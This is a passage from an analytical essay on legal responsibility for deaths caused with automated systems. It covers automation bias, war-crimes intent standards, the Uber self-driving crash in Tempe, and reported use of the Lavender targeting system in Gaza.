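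Under Article 30, training matters only as evidence of what the operator knew. It can also help the defence, because operators who were taught to trust the system, as the US Army taught its Patriot crews, will find it easier to show that they honestly believed the system was right.

### Prosecutions so far

By 2025 no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, according to Bo's *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Older cases show how armies and courts deal with similar mistakes.

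In October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Drake, in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes the errors that led to the attack. The aircraft's video feed had failed and its coordinates led to an empty field, so the crew searched by eye and chose a building that looked like the target. Their superiors confirmed its location without checking their list of protected sites. The military concluded that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional, and gave 16 people administrative punishments.

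Drake classes the gunship as a semi-autonomous weapon, but this was mostly a case of people trusting other people. The coordinates eventually led to the correct building, but the attack on the hospital continued. A trial of the crew could not have settled much about automation bias, though it might have tested whether any of them had been reckless.

In January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian investigators reported that the unit had not realigned its radar after moving, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. A military court sent the unit's commander to prison in 2023. Iran's judiciary said he had fired without permission and against orders, so he seems to have been convicted more for disobedience than for trusting the display. Many of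 the victims' families rejected the trial as a sham.

Mistakes about a target protect soldiers because soldiers may lawfully attack military targets. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murdering the 298 people aboard Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile had brought down over Ukraine in 2014. The court held that even if the crew had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, this would not help the defendants, because they had no right to shoot down any aircraft.

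Soldiers who do have that right can face lesser charges at home. American military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty through neglect, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the operator suspected anything about the van.

### Does the machine make the gap larger?

Lawyers call it an "accountability gap" when an attack would be a war crime if someone had the required state of mind, but nobody did. Heller argues that this is a poor reason to ban autonomous weapons, because human soldiers benefit from the same gap. A soldier who looks at the van through binoculars, mistakes it for a military truck and fires is no guiltier than the drone's operator. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, so the existing gap is not small.

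He thinks the objection has force only if autonomous weapons would make more of these unpunishable errors than soldiers do, and he expects them eventually to make fewer in many situations. He also thinks that having many people involved can make it easier to find someone to convict, since a programmer may have known about a flaw that the operator didn't know about.

Bo agrees that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She argues that the word "mistake" can hide a series of failures, and that each person involved in a strike can believe someone else was responsible. She doubts that we can compare human errors with machine errors, because most military AI works alongside people and they produce errors together. There are also few reliable figures on how often people alone choose the wrong target.

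In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) replies that human error can be studied and that armies already have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. He accepts that automation bias is a reasonable worry, but only when a machine's recommendations are wrong. When they are right, the danger is that people will reject them. He concludes that we want humans in the loop only when we cannot trust the weapon. He does not address Bo's argument that responsibility disappears among the people involved.

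Heller is right that the law treats the soldier and the operator alike if both are honestly mistaken. But comparing error rates can be misleading, because software can also increase the number of attacks. Suppose soldiers choose ten targets a week and get 20% of them wrong, while operators with software approve 100 a week and get 5% wrong. Mistaken attacks rise from two to five a week, even though the error rate falls by three-quarters.

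Software may also turn reckless errors into honest ones. A soldier who judges the van himself may notice the luggage and hesitate, and is reckless if he fires anyway, whereas an operator who reads "military vehicle" may never hesitate. Bo made a related argument in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). She favoured reading the crime of attacking civilians to include people who knowingly accept the risk of killing them. But she thought most cases of humans working with machines would not meet even this standard, because machines change the conditions in which people form their beliefs. If she is right, the responsibility gap could grow even if the number of errors stayed the same.

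People can also become certain of something false without a machine's recommendation, as the crew of the Vincennes did. But automation may make such mistakes more likely. In the simulated engine fire described earlier, pilots shut down the wrong engine far more often when the checklist was automated.

Heller's choice between humans in the loop and humans out of it is also too simple. A generally reliable system can still make mistakes with loaded vans. Independent evidence, like the radio in the invented air-defence example, can expose some of those errors. That is a reason to keep a person involved even when the machine is fairly good, provided the person has such evidence and the time to use it.

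### New offences

Coco discusses several ways to make more operators liable. One is a separate crime of recklessly perpetrating an international crime, which the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin has proposed. It would cover the operator who had been warned, saw the luggage and approved the attack. This is the easiest extension to defend, because that operator knowingly risked other people's lives, and a separate offence would distinguish them from someone who set out to kill civilians.

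A crime of recklessness would not cover most operators with automation bias, because they don't doubt the software. It could also discourage checking. An operator who looks at the video and begins to doubt the software risks prison by going ahead, while one who never looks is safe unless a prosecutor can show that the operator knew the risk of not looking.

A negligence offence would remove most of that advantage, because failing to look could itself be the fault. The main objection is that criminal punishment should depend on personal culpability, and some people think a person who never realised the danger does not deserve it. Coco mentions this debate but does not pursue it. Hart's answer, discussed earlier, was that punishing negligence is fair if the person could have taken the precaution they failed to take.

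The offence could meet that condition by requiring the prosecutor to prove a gross failure and show that this operator had enough time, equipment and training to catch the mistake. An operator with 40 seconds, a working video feed and a warning about loaded vans could fairly be convicted for not looking, but one with five seconds and no video could not. Without such limits, a negligence offence would make it easy to blame the last person to touch the system. Bo warns that courts may misplace responsibility in this way, as investigators have done in some aviation accidents by blaming pilots for failures of automated systems.

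The Rome Statute already accepts something like negligence for military commanders, who can be guilty if they "should have known" that their forces were committing crimes. But Coco and Heller both point out that on the usual reading, there must first be a crime by a subordinate. If the operator's honest mistake means that there was none, the commander escapes this charge as well, even if the commander set a pace that left no time for checks. Making the operator's negligence a crime could therefore expose commanders too, which may matter more than convicting the operators. (Another proposal, discussed later, would presume that some commanders were reckless.)

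Coco also raises the possibility of strict liability, which requires no fault. A court would then convict an operator who had studied the video, asked a colleague and still missed luggage hidden under a tarpaulin. This is very hard to reconcile with personal culpability. Strict liability would also worsen the problem of wrongful overrides discussed earlier, because even careful checking would not protect an operator. It makes more sense for the state, which could compensate the family without anyone having to prove who was at fault.

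Whatever the offence, a court needs evidence of what the operator was thinking. Coco suggests the law could require operators to explain fully why they approved an attack or chose not to stop it. A written explanation would make it harder for operators to invent a belief afterwards, and having to write one might prompt them to look at the video. But nobody can write a full explanation in 40 seconds, so the rule would work only if armies gave operators more time.

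## The self-driving test death in Arizona and the shares of operator, company and designer

By 2025 no court had tried anyone over an AI targeting system, but prosecutors in Arizona had charged a civilian whose job was to supervise an automated machine. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. Writers on autonomous weapons cite the case because prosecutors charged her and not Uber.

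### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car and its driver did:

| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
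| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay out of its path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
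| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not tell that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried about false alarms, and the car did not warn the driver during it. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not merely to make it less severe. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

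Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

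The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, which may have taught her to expect few problems. But the show began streaming about three minutes before the car reached the public road, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull drive. Uber had also told its drivers during training not to use their phones. Complacency helps explain why she thought she could watch television safely, but does little to excuse her.

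### What the company had done

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's light regulation of test cars.

Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements.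 The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The company had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

### Why only the driver faced charges

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office offered no further explanation. She made the decision eight months before the NTSB finished its report, so she did not have its full findings about the company. Meyer (2019) reported that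 Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

Polk returned the case to the local prosecutors and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver "would or should have seen". A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). ABC15 reported that the offence would become a misdemeanor if she completed the probation, whereas negligent homicide carried at least a year in prison.

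In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Vasquez therefore admitted to a more blameworthy state of mind than the original charge required, but to a lesser crime, because endangerment does not require a death. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided how far complacency, or Uber's conduct, reduced her blame.

### How far the comparison with weapons holds

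Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* compares self-driving cars with weapons because both depend on software that recognises objects, and both can kill people whom nobody meant to kill. But Arizona could charge Vasquez with negligence, which is not enough for a war crime. If she had been supervising an armed drone and had missed a family in its path because she was watching television, the International Criminal Court would probably have had no case against her.

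Vasquez's error was also simpler than most of those considered so far. She was on the loop and made an omission error, rather than weighing and accepting a machine's recommendation. The evidence she needed was visible through the windscreen, whereas a weapon operator may see only what the system displays. Stopping a car is usually safe, too, while holding fire can lead to deaths.

The comparison fits the organisation better than the operator. Uber knew its software was unfinished and relied on an operator to catch its mistakes, but it gave her more to do and seldom checked whether she was doing it. Armies can make the same mistake, as the US Army did with its Patriot crews. An army also often trains the operator, chooses the system and investigates the death, a more serious conflict of interest than the one that moved the Uber case to another county.

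### Who can foresee the error

Designers and managers affect whether people defer to a machine. They choose which evidence the interface makes easy to see, what happens by default if the operator does nothing, and how much time the workload leaves for checking. Even making the system more reliable has a drawback, because people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer.

The people who make these choices can usually foresee the result better than an operator can. Suppose each operator faces one dangerous machine error a year and misses one in ten of these errors. An operator can expect to get through the year without an accident, but a company with 250 operators should expect about 25 accidents. The company can also compare designs, while the operator knows only the one they use.

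Besides statistics, Uber had specific evidence from its own checks that drivers used their phones. Its training included motorised dummies that stepped out like jaywalkers, so it expected people to cross where they shouldn't. Yet it left the software unable to anticipate jaywalkers and relied on the driver instead.

Uber had a duty to keep its drivers attentive because it used their attention as the main protection against known faults in its software. Foreseeing misconduct may not be enough to make a company responsible for it. Every carmaker knows that some of its customers will drive drunk, but carmakers do not rely on their customers' sobriety to compensate for faulty brakes. After the crash, Uber again put two people in each car, installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Some of these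 changes took engineering work, but Uber had normally put a second person in the car until the autumn before the crash.

An interface can also affect how responsible people feel. In *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, worried that weapon interfaces put a "moral buffer" between operators and the people they kill, by making the act feel remote and letting operators treat the computer as the one that decided. An operator who clicks "approve" beside a red icon may find it easier to avoid thinking about who is in the van than one who has to look at the luggage on its roof.

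Cummings's argument about moral buffers fits the finding that students who thought an aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions. But feeling less responsible does not make a person less responsible. A moral buffer is a reason to blame the designer for encouraging carelessness, but it excuses the operator only if it also hid something they needed to see.

### The moral crumple zone

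A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that human operators can similarly protect the reputation of a system and its makers when they take the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open but appeared closed on the control panel, where a light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and made the accident worse, and much of the early criticism focused on them.

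Vasquez fits the description of a moral crumple zone only partly. She took all the criminal blame for a failure that Uber had helped to cause, but she had a good deal of control, since she could have prevented the death by watching the road. Applying the term to her is a fair criticism of the prosecutors' decision about Uber, but not a defence of her conduct.

Some evidence suggests that using a machine can reduce the blame a person receives. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 people solve logic puzzles that determined another participant's pay. They could use their own answers or delegate the puzzles, either to another person or to an algorithm that performed equally well. When delegation led to a bad result, participants judged the delegator less harshly if the algorithm, rather than the other person, had made the mistake.

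This is consistent with Elish, because the people in the experiment chose to hand the task to a machine and did not have to supervise it. They resemble a commander who adopts a targeting system more than the operator who uses it. Delegating to a machine may therefore reduce the blame on those who decide to use it while leaving its supervisor open to blame. However, a laboratory game with a few euros at stake is weak evidence about how people judge a killing.

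### Measuring the operator's causal share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much an operator contributes to what a system does. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A choice that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. If the operator makes the final decision, their share is:

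share = (uncertainty about the operator's action once we know the machine's output) ÷ (uncertainty about the action before we know it)

An operator's share is 0 if they always obey the machine, because we can then predict their decisions exactly from its output, and 1 if their decisions are unrelated to the output.

In the hypothetical air-defence example, the operator can also radio each aircraft. The system flags 1,400 of 10,000 tracks, and 450 of the flagged tracks are friendly.

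| Operator's rule | Friendly aircraft fired on | Hostile aircraft missed | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on every flagged aircraft | 450 | 50 | 0% |
| Fire on flagged aircraft that do not answer | 90 | 126 | 27% |
| Ignore the flags and fire on every aircraft that does not answer | 1,800 | 80 | 89% |

Under the middle rule, the operator fires on 964 of the 10,000 tracks, which gives an entropy of 0.457 bits. Once we know which tracks are flagged, only those are uncertain, because the operator never fires on the others. The operator fires on 69% of the flagged tracks, which gives an entropy of 0.895 bits. Flagged tracks make up 14% of the total, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.125 bits, or 27% of the original 0.457.

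A small share does not imply little blame. The operator who never touches the radio has a share of zero because they deferred completely, and that should not excuse them. A large share is not good in itself either, since the operator with 89% shoots down the most friendly aircraft.

Douer and Meyer calculate the share a rational operator would have with the same information, which is a more useful measure. Here it is 27%, if the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad. A rational operator could therefore have contributed something, so an operator who contributed nothing has a failure to explain. If the rational operator's share were close to zero, the operator would have had little to add, and it would make little sense to blame them for obeying the machine.

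In Douer and Meyer's example of an autonomous weapon, the rational operator's share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects. That share is the same whether the operator is in the loop or on it, provided that time is not a factor. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. But the model assumes that operators know how good the machine is, and it ignores time pressure. The share is also an average over many decisions, like Guo and colleagues' measure of over-reliance, which limits its use in an inquiry into a single death.

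Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, an operator starts washing it with detergent. The alerts are right 99.975% of the time, while operators estimate that they remember a tank's state correctly 90% of the time. Washing a full tank costs about 5,000 shekels, and walking over to check an empty one costs 750. Even an operator who suspects a false alarm does better on average by following the alert, so a rational operator's share of responsibility is zero.

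The researchers then described an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. Of the five participants, a control-room operator thought this person bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, a production worker and two managers held them largely or fully responsible. The sample is small, but the answers are what Elish would predict.

The supervisor did have a point, though, because in the story a colleague had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called to ask. The calculation included only two options, obeying the alert or making a 15-minute trip to the tank. If a quick call is possible, a rational operator who has doubts might make it, and their share is no longer zero. With weapons too, an operator's causal share depends partly on which checks the designer and the army have made available.

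### When a programmer has enough control

A programmer may write the code years before it kills anyone, with many other people and events in between. Bo argues that the programmer can still have enough control to be criminally responsible if they could understand and foresee the risk, and if preventing it was part of their job.

The Tempe software seems to meet the condition of foreseeability. People often cross roads away from crosswalks. The software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, a flaw in the algorithm's design, which Bo places within programmers' control. In a simulation of the crash, Uber's later software recognised Herzberg and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Responsibility for preventing the danger is less clear, because a programmer may have relied on managers' assurances that two attentive people would be in the car.

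Bo is more doubtful about holding programmers responsible for training data that someone else mislabelled, for failures of communication, or for attacks that nobody could have foreseen. She also thinks interfaces are arguably not the programmers' job, although a bad interface might relieve the driver of criminal responsibility. Her view is reasonable for an individual programmer but risky as a general approach. If everyone in a company has a narrow enough job, nobody will be responsible for how the parts work together, so someone senior should have that duty.

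A defence lawyer for Uber's managers could argue that Vasquez's decision to watch television broke the causal chain between their choices and the death. Bo discusses a theory of causation in which someone else's intervention breaks the chain if it happened by chance, but not if the accused's own conduct helped bring it about. Removing the second person and neglecting the camera recordings made a lapse like hers more likely, so it did not happen by chance.

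For weapons, the programmer's state of mind is a further obstacle to conviction, as the operator's is. A programmer who carelessly overlooked the difference between loaded vans and military trucks would not be guilty, and one who knew the software confused them and released it anyway might be guilty only where recklessness is enough to convict. Programmers who update a system during an operation are easier to hold responsible, because they may be able to foresee the risk in a particular attack.

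### Does the designer's fault reduce the operator's?

When a court divides compensation, the shares have to add up to 100%, so a larger share for the company means a smaller one for the driver. Moral and criminal blame have no fixed total to divide. If two people separately leave a gate open and a child wanders onto a railway line, one person's fault does not halve the other's guilt.

A designer's fault reduces an operator's blame only if it made the right decision harder for the operator to reach. Uber's choices differ in this respect:

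| Uber's choice | What it changed for the driver | Effect on her blame |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off Volvo's emergency braking | Her lapse was more likely to kill | None, since watching the road was just as easy |
| Removing the second person | She had more to do, and nobody beside her to keep her alert | Some mitigation |
| Rarely checking the camera recordings | A bad habit could go uncorrected | Slight mitigation |
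| Giving no warning during the one-second pause | She had no time to react to the car's alert | Little, since her job was to watch without waiting for one |

Together these choices lessen Vasquez's fault but do not excuse it. They also make Uber's fault serious. The company would have been at fault even if she had looked up in time, because it exposed people to the risk on every trip.

A known defect can also make an operator more culpable. Vasquez was supervising an experimental car and knew from training that it had limitations, which gave her more reason to watch the road than the owner of a finished product would have. If Uber had told her that the software was almost perfect, the same defects would have counted in her favour. A manufacturer's warning therefore moves some responsibility to the operator but, as with an army's training, only if the operator has the time and means to act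 on it.

### The European rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act puts part of this duty on designers. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in policing or recruitment, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

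Article 14's provision on automation bias is weaker than it sounds, because awareness alone does not reliably prevent the bias and a provider might try to comply with a paragraph in the manual. The requirement that people be able to oversee the system effectively is more promising, because a regulator could test compliance by checking how often overseers catch planted errors. Article 14 does not settle when an operator is guilty of a crime, but a provider that ignored it would find it harder to claim that the operator's deference to the system was unforeseeable.

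These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Even then, Article 14 would not directly cover a car like Uber's, because cars fall under separate vehicle rules. However, EU lawmakers must take Article 14's requirements into account when they add to those rules.

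The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells image-recognition software to a police force will have to design it with automation bias in mind, but it has no such duty under the Act for a version built solely to choose military targets. An army could still write the requirements of Article 14 into its contracts.

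## Lavender in Gaza and the proposal to presume recklessness

Armies mostly decide for themselves how carefully their operators must check the targets a machine selects. In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, some Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each person before approving them to be killed, because the army required no more. If that is true, automation bias does little to explain their approvals, and much of the blame belongs to the commanders who set the procedure.

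### What officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. By their account, which the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reprints, the system learned the characteristics of known militants, such as changing phones often, and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. People who scored above a threshold went on a list of potential targets, which held 37,000 names at its longest.

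About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% belonged to people linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. For suspected junior militants, officers only had to confirm that the target was a man, because the army believed the armed groups had no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he "had zero added value as a human" and spent about 20 seconds on each of the dozens of names he dealt with every day.

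That check could not catch most of the known errors. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. B. said most of its mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

An invented example shows how little the check would add. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, of whom 900 are militants, and the other 100 include 20 women. Removing the women leaves 980 men, so the chance that a marked person is a militant rises only from 90% to 92%. If the officers also checked who was now using each phone, and this caught 60 of the 80 remaining errors, the chance would rise to 98%.

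The 10% error rate is uncertain. The sample was checked for links to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, not for whether people were lawful targets. B. also said officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of names. If 20,000 of the 37,000 people had high scores and a 5% error rate, and the other 17,000 had a 16% error rate, the overall rate would still be about 10%. But an officer who received only low-scoring names on such a day would approve the wrong person about three times as often as one who received only high-scoring names.

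### What is established and what is disputed

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian, saying it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In December 2024, Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post published a second investigation, based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the military's systems.

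| | Abraham's officers | Dwoskin's sources | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Lavender score people? | Yes, from 1 to 100 | Yes, as a percentage | No AI system predicts who is a terrorist |
| How long did a check take? | About 20 seconds | Three minutes to five hours, for Lavender and another system | No time given |
| What did the check require? | That the target was male | One human source instead of the earlier two, but sometimes none, or only that the target was male | An independent examination of every target |
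| How often was Lavender wrong? | About 10% of the time | No figure | No figure |

The evidence that Lavender scores people is strong. Both investigations report it, and +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli commander described ranking people by how closely they resembled known militants and setting a threshold. Both also report that officers sometimes checked only the target's sex. The military's statement is partly compatible with that finding, because it describes what the military's directives require, and some units may not have followed them.

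People still dispute how common such cursory checks were. The figure of 20 seconds comes from anonymous officers, whose accounts are not fully consistent. One said that mass strikes on junior militants ended after a week or two, which is about when the army reportedly approved Lavender's list for general use. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

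Kahn and colleagues go further and call the reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". They cite Dwoskin's investigation and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. Dwoskin's sources describe longer checks, but they also describe attacks with no corroboration, and she does not report that commanders chose a confidence level for Lavender. Better evidence that they chose one comes from the officers Abraham interviewed, who described the sample test and the changing threshold. That evidence is also compatible with the officers' account of 20-second checks, since a commander who has accepted a 10% error rate has little reason to demand longer ones.

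### Bias or orders?

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may be trusting the machine too much or may be following procedure. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction, attributing over-reliance mainly to human error except where the standard procedure requires operators to follow recommendations uncritically.

B.'s account sounds more like obedience than bias, because he knew that Lavender made mistakes and that his check would miss most of them. When a sample has shown that roughly 90% of marked men are militants, an officer is justified in thinking a marked man is about 90% likely to be one. But it is wrong to kill the man, and often his family, on that evidence when a better check was possible.

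Lack of time does not fully explain the short checks, which look more like a choice than a physical limit. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 60 names a day needs only 20 minutes. Three minutes on each would take three hours, which is a lot but not obviously impossible. The officers did have other work, though, and B. said their superiors shouted at them for more targets.

Trust in the machine may still have influenced the procedure. B. said that officers made fuller checks at first and dropped them after finding that Lavender was usually right, which sounds like complacency. He also said that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and that the machine's coldness "made it easier". That is close to what Cummings meant by a moral buffer. If commanders relaxed the rules because good results had made them overconfident, they have less excuse than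 an operator with seconds to decide, because they had days to think.

The procedure makes a large difference to the blame:

| What the army required | What the officer did | Officer's blame | Commander's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent check, with time to do it | Skipped it because the machine was usually right | Substantial, with automation bias as weak mitigation | Small, unless the commander knew and did nothing |
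| An independent check, but too many targets to do it | Skipped it to keep up | Reduced by the workload | Substantial, because the demands were incompatible |
| Only a check of the target's sex | Did that check, knowing that many errors would get through | Reduced by rank and orders, but not by bias | Greatest, because the commander chose to accept the errors |

The officer in the bottom row cannot plead automation bias, because the machine's output did not mislead them. They can plead that they were junior, that they might have faced punishment for refusing, and that they assumed military lawyers had approved the policy. These are reasons to blame them less, but the reasons concern obedience rather than automation bias. Under the Rome Statute, an order is a defence to a war crime only if the person had a legal duty to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly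 unlawful.

Some officers had more freedom than this. One told Abraham that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets came home, "totally of my own accord", so he cannot blame that decision on a superior's order. According to Dwoskin, poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people based on Lavender's output alone, although the rule at the time reportedly still required one human source. They may have broken the rule, or a superior may have waived it.

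Investigators could often distinguish automation bias from the effect of orders by comparing officers who worked under the same procedure. If some regularly took ten minutes and rejected names while others approved everything in seconds, the differences would point to individual habits. If everyone took 20 seconds, the procedure would be the more likely explanation. A record of what happened to officers who refused a name would also help, because a written right to refuse gives officers little real choice if superiors punish them for using it.

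### Does a known error rate make approval reckless?

An officer who approves 60 names at a 10% error rate should expect about six to be wrong. As with the operator who knew that 2% of the software's targets were wrong, this knowledge supports a finding of recklessness only if the risk was unjustified. The risk is harder to justify here because it is five times as high and the targets were mostly junior militants, whom one officer called "garbage targets". Officers reportedly struck them at home, so a mistake could kill a whole family for no military gain. A defender of the policy told Abraham that in war there is no time to examine every target. That might justify the risk if the target was about to attack, but hardly if the army could have waited.

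An officer who knew about the 10% error rate and a better available check would therefore be reckless. Believing that commanders had found the risk acceptable would lessen the officer's blame, but the officer would still have known about the risk. An officer whom nobody had told about the error rate might be negligent or entirely innocent.

Additional Protocol I, which Israel has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not specify how much doubt. A 10% chance of error in each attack is far below the near-certainty that the International Criminal Court has demanded under Article 30 of the Rome Statute.

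The commander who adopts the policy is in a different position, because mistakes are practically certain across thousands of attacks. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would die "in the ordinary course of events". The commander could reply that each attack was aimed at a militant, so civilians were never its intended object. The prosecutor's argument is also too broad, because any general who starts a long bombing campaign can be sure that some strikes will hit the wrong people, and that does not make every such campaign a crime. The more serious charge is that the commander decided to do without a better check that was available, which is closer to recklessness than to intent.

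The army's sample test would be important evidence against the commander because it proves that the army knew about the errors, though it also shows that someone tried to measure them. A commander who never ordered a test would be harder to convict, so the law can give commanders an incentive not to test.

### A presumption against commanders

Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, proposes a "rebuttable presumption of recklessness" to solve this problem. It would apply to commanders who authorise high-risk decision-support systems, or fail to prevent their use, when they can expect a significant risk of unlawful harm. The commander would be liable unless he or she could show due diligence in deploying the system, so the prosecutor would not have to prove what the commander was thinking.

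Cho proposes shifting the burden because opaque software makes a commander's state of mind hard to prove, and because the commander has more responsibility for the system. Commanders can also obtain the test results, written procedures and operator complaints more easily than a foreign prosecutor can. If they keep no such records, the presumption would count against them.

The effect of presuming recklessness depends on what counts as due diligence. If one test is enough, the person who approved Lavender could cite the sample of several hundred names. A stricter standard would require a new test whenever officers lowered the threshold and a check designed to catch known errors, such as borrowed phones. By the officers' account, the army would fail that standard.

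The presumption could help operators by giving commanders a reason to allow enough time for checks. But it could also harm them, because a commander might try to prove diligence with thousands of forms on which operators certified that they had examined each target independently. If the pace made independent examination impossible, the forms would protect the commander and incriminate the operators, who would become a moral crumple zone. A court should therefore ask how long the certified checks took and whether anyone ever rejected a target.

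### The presumption of innocence

Cho's proposal conflicts with the Rome Statute. Article 66 places the burden of proof on the prosecutor, and Article 67 protects the accused from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". The court could not adopt the presumption unless the statute were amended.

The objection also concerns fairness, because the presumption could punish an individual for the state's secrecy. Suppose a colonel insisted on careful tests and delayed the system until it passed, but the army has classified the results and refuses to release them. The colonel was not reckless but might be unable to prove it.

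National legislators have somewhat more freedom. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a smuggling case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that criminal law may contain presumptions if states keep them within reasonable limits. Those limits depend partly on what is at stake, so a presumption that could lead to a war-crimes conviction would need much stronger safeguards than one used for smuggling.

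A new offence could achieve most of Cho's aim without reversing the burden of proof. It would punish commanders for authorising a high-risk system without testing it or without giving operators a workable way to check it. The prosecutor would have to prove that failure, which is usually easier than proving what someone was thinking. A conviction would also describe the commander's fault more accurately, as a serious lack of care rather than a deliberate attack on civilians.

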